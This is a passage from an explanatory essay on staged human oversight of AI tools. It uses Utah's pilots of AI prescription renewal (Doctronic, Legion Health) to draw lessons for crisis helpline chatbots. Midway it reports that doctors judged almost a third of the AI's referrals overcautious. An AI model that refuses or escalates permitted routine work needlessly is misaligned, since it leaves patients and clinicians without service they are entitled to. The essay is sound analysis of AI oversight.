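Utah is testing this kind of staged release with AI that renews prescriptions. The state can suspend specific rules for a company for 12 months while it collects evidence. It signed its first medical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any recent change in health. It is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

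The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The original plan moved to phase two too quickly. Doctronic's list had nearly 200 drugs, so 250 patients would have meant little more than one per drug. The agreement also named several things to measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no pass mark for any of them. The state has since fixed the first problem. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within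 that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

A second pilot, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the agreement to mid-March 2026. The pilot excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances. The AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

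According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's agreement requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The higher threshold in the second phase makes sense because a mistake may reach the patient before a doctor sees it. But 250 requests are too few to establish reliably that the agreement rate is above 98%. Legion would pass with four disagreements, and the true rate of disagreement could still be about 4%.

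In Utah's newer pilots, AI may diagnose and treat a few minor conditions such as mild acne. The pilots need at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the situations in which the AI must hand over. The rule about hard stops is the better one for a helpline to copy, because an overall agreement rate counts a missed overdose the same as a minor disagreement.

### What the pilots have found

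After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses in how the system handled deliberate attempts to trick it. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most measurements of them until later phases.

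The state then released five-month results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought almost a third of these referrals were overcautious. The office said it was in no hurry to reduce this caution.

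An agreement rate of 91% would fail Legion's standard and that of the newer pilots. In six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI was ready to renew the prescription and the doctor wasn't. In phase two, those prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy. Many of them might have been harmless, though, and doctors also disagree with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore has companies compare the AI's rate of disagreement with reviewers against a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Helplines could do the same by giving some conversations to two supervisors.

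### The doctors' objections

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

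That is a good answer for phase one, but many of the objections concern later phases. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe for independent use. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In JAMA Health Forum, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, predicted scope creep, in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

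The critics are right about the limits of agreement as evidence. Phase two still looks like a reasonable way to gather some of the missing evidence, since doctors would check 1,000 renewals that had gone out without their review. Follow-up is the weaker part of the design. Doctronic must report harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who feels worse may never tell the company. Calling a random sample of patients a month later would reveal more than another thousand cases in which a doctor agreed with the AI.

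A crisis line should be slower than Utah to move from reviewing the AI's output beforehand to reviewing it afterwards. A supervisor who finds a harmful message the next morning may be too late to prevent harm, whereas a doctor who spots a bad prescription renewal by then can often phone the pharmacy or the patient in time.

### When to go back a step

A service should decide before launch which events will return a tool to a stricter tier or an earlier step. Otherwise it will have to argue about this during a crisis, when the tool is saving money and people are used to it. At least four events should trigger the return.

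In Utah's newer pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers a pause and a return to full human review. This happens before anyone has established the cause, as it should. It works only if the service has people to do the reviewing. A helpline that has cut those shifts will have to switch the tool off.

When the model or prompt changes, clean cases from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so the count for the rule of three should start again. Full review after every small change in wording would be excessive, so a sensible compromise for a minor edit is to rerun the standard tests and review everything for a week. If the supplier replaces the model, the service should start again from silent running. The helpline also has to know about the change, and NEDA says it didn't know in Tessa's case.

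**New groups of users.** A chatbot that did well with adults may do badly with 14-year-olds or in a second language. Utah's rule for medications applies here too, so each new group should need its own evidence before the check loosens for it.

If 1% of the copilot's drafts are wrong and the share of those that counsellors catch falls from 60% to 40%, the number of wrong drafts reaching users rises from 800 to 1,200 a month. The helpline can then limit open chats or drafts until a new test shows that the catch rate has recovered.

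Tightening the human check should require less evidence than loosening it. Suppose counsellors catch 30 of 50 planted errors in spring and 22 of 50 in autumn. Chance could explain the difference, but the service should still tighten the check, because someone could die if a real decline is ignored for a month, and a month of unnecessary caution takes up some staff time.

Permission to use a lighter check should also expire. Unless the state extends them, Utah's agreements lapse after 12 months and the ordinary rules apply again. A helpline could likewise return a tool to full review by default if nobody has looked at the evidence for a year. The manager whose budget benefits from the lighter check shouldn't make the decision.

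### Letting users choose

The discussion above assumes one level of oversight for everyone who uses a tool, but Pham and colleagues, in their paper on the Indian copilot, suggest dividing people by preference. Users willing to talk to an autonomous AI counsellor would do so, with a human available for escalation, and those who want or need a person would get one. With fewer conversations to handle, the human counsellors could use AI tools designed to keep them engaged and improve their skills, instead of tools designed for speed.

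The idea is attractive because it shortens the queue without forcing software on anyone who wants a human. But Pham and colleagues leave open whether it is feasible, and they didn't test AI counselling without a human.

It isn't clear how many people would choose the AI. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a survey in which one in four Americans preferred a chatbot to a human therapist, but that question was about therapy in general, and someone in crisis may feel differently. A long wait for a human would also lead some people to choose the chatbot.

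If a quarter of the example helpline's users chose the AI, it would handle 2,500 conversations a month. At the average level of risk, 75 of those would involve imminent danger. A detector with 95% sensitivity would miss about four of them, and one with 85% would miss about 11. Preferring the AI doesn't mean that someone is safe with it, and the real numbers could be higher if people at greater risk are more likely to choose it.

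The user's choice is therefore a reason to offer the AI, but it can't lower the tier. The AI pathway would still have to go through the same steps, starting with a person reading every message. To test the idea, a helpline could randomly assign people who say they would accept either the AI or a counsellor to one of the two. It could compare how many in each group leave early, how many ask to switch, and how people are doing a week later. Anyone who asks to switch should get the place in the queue they would have had if they had chosen a counsellor at the start.
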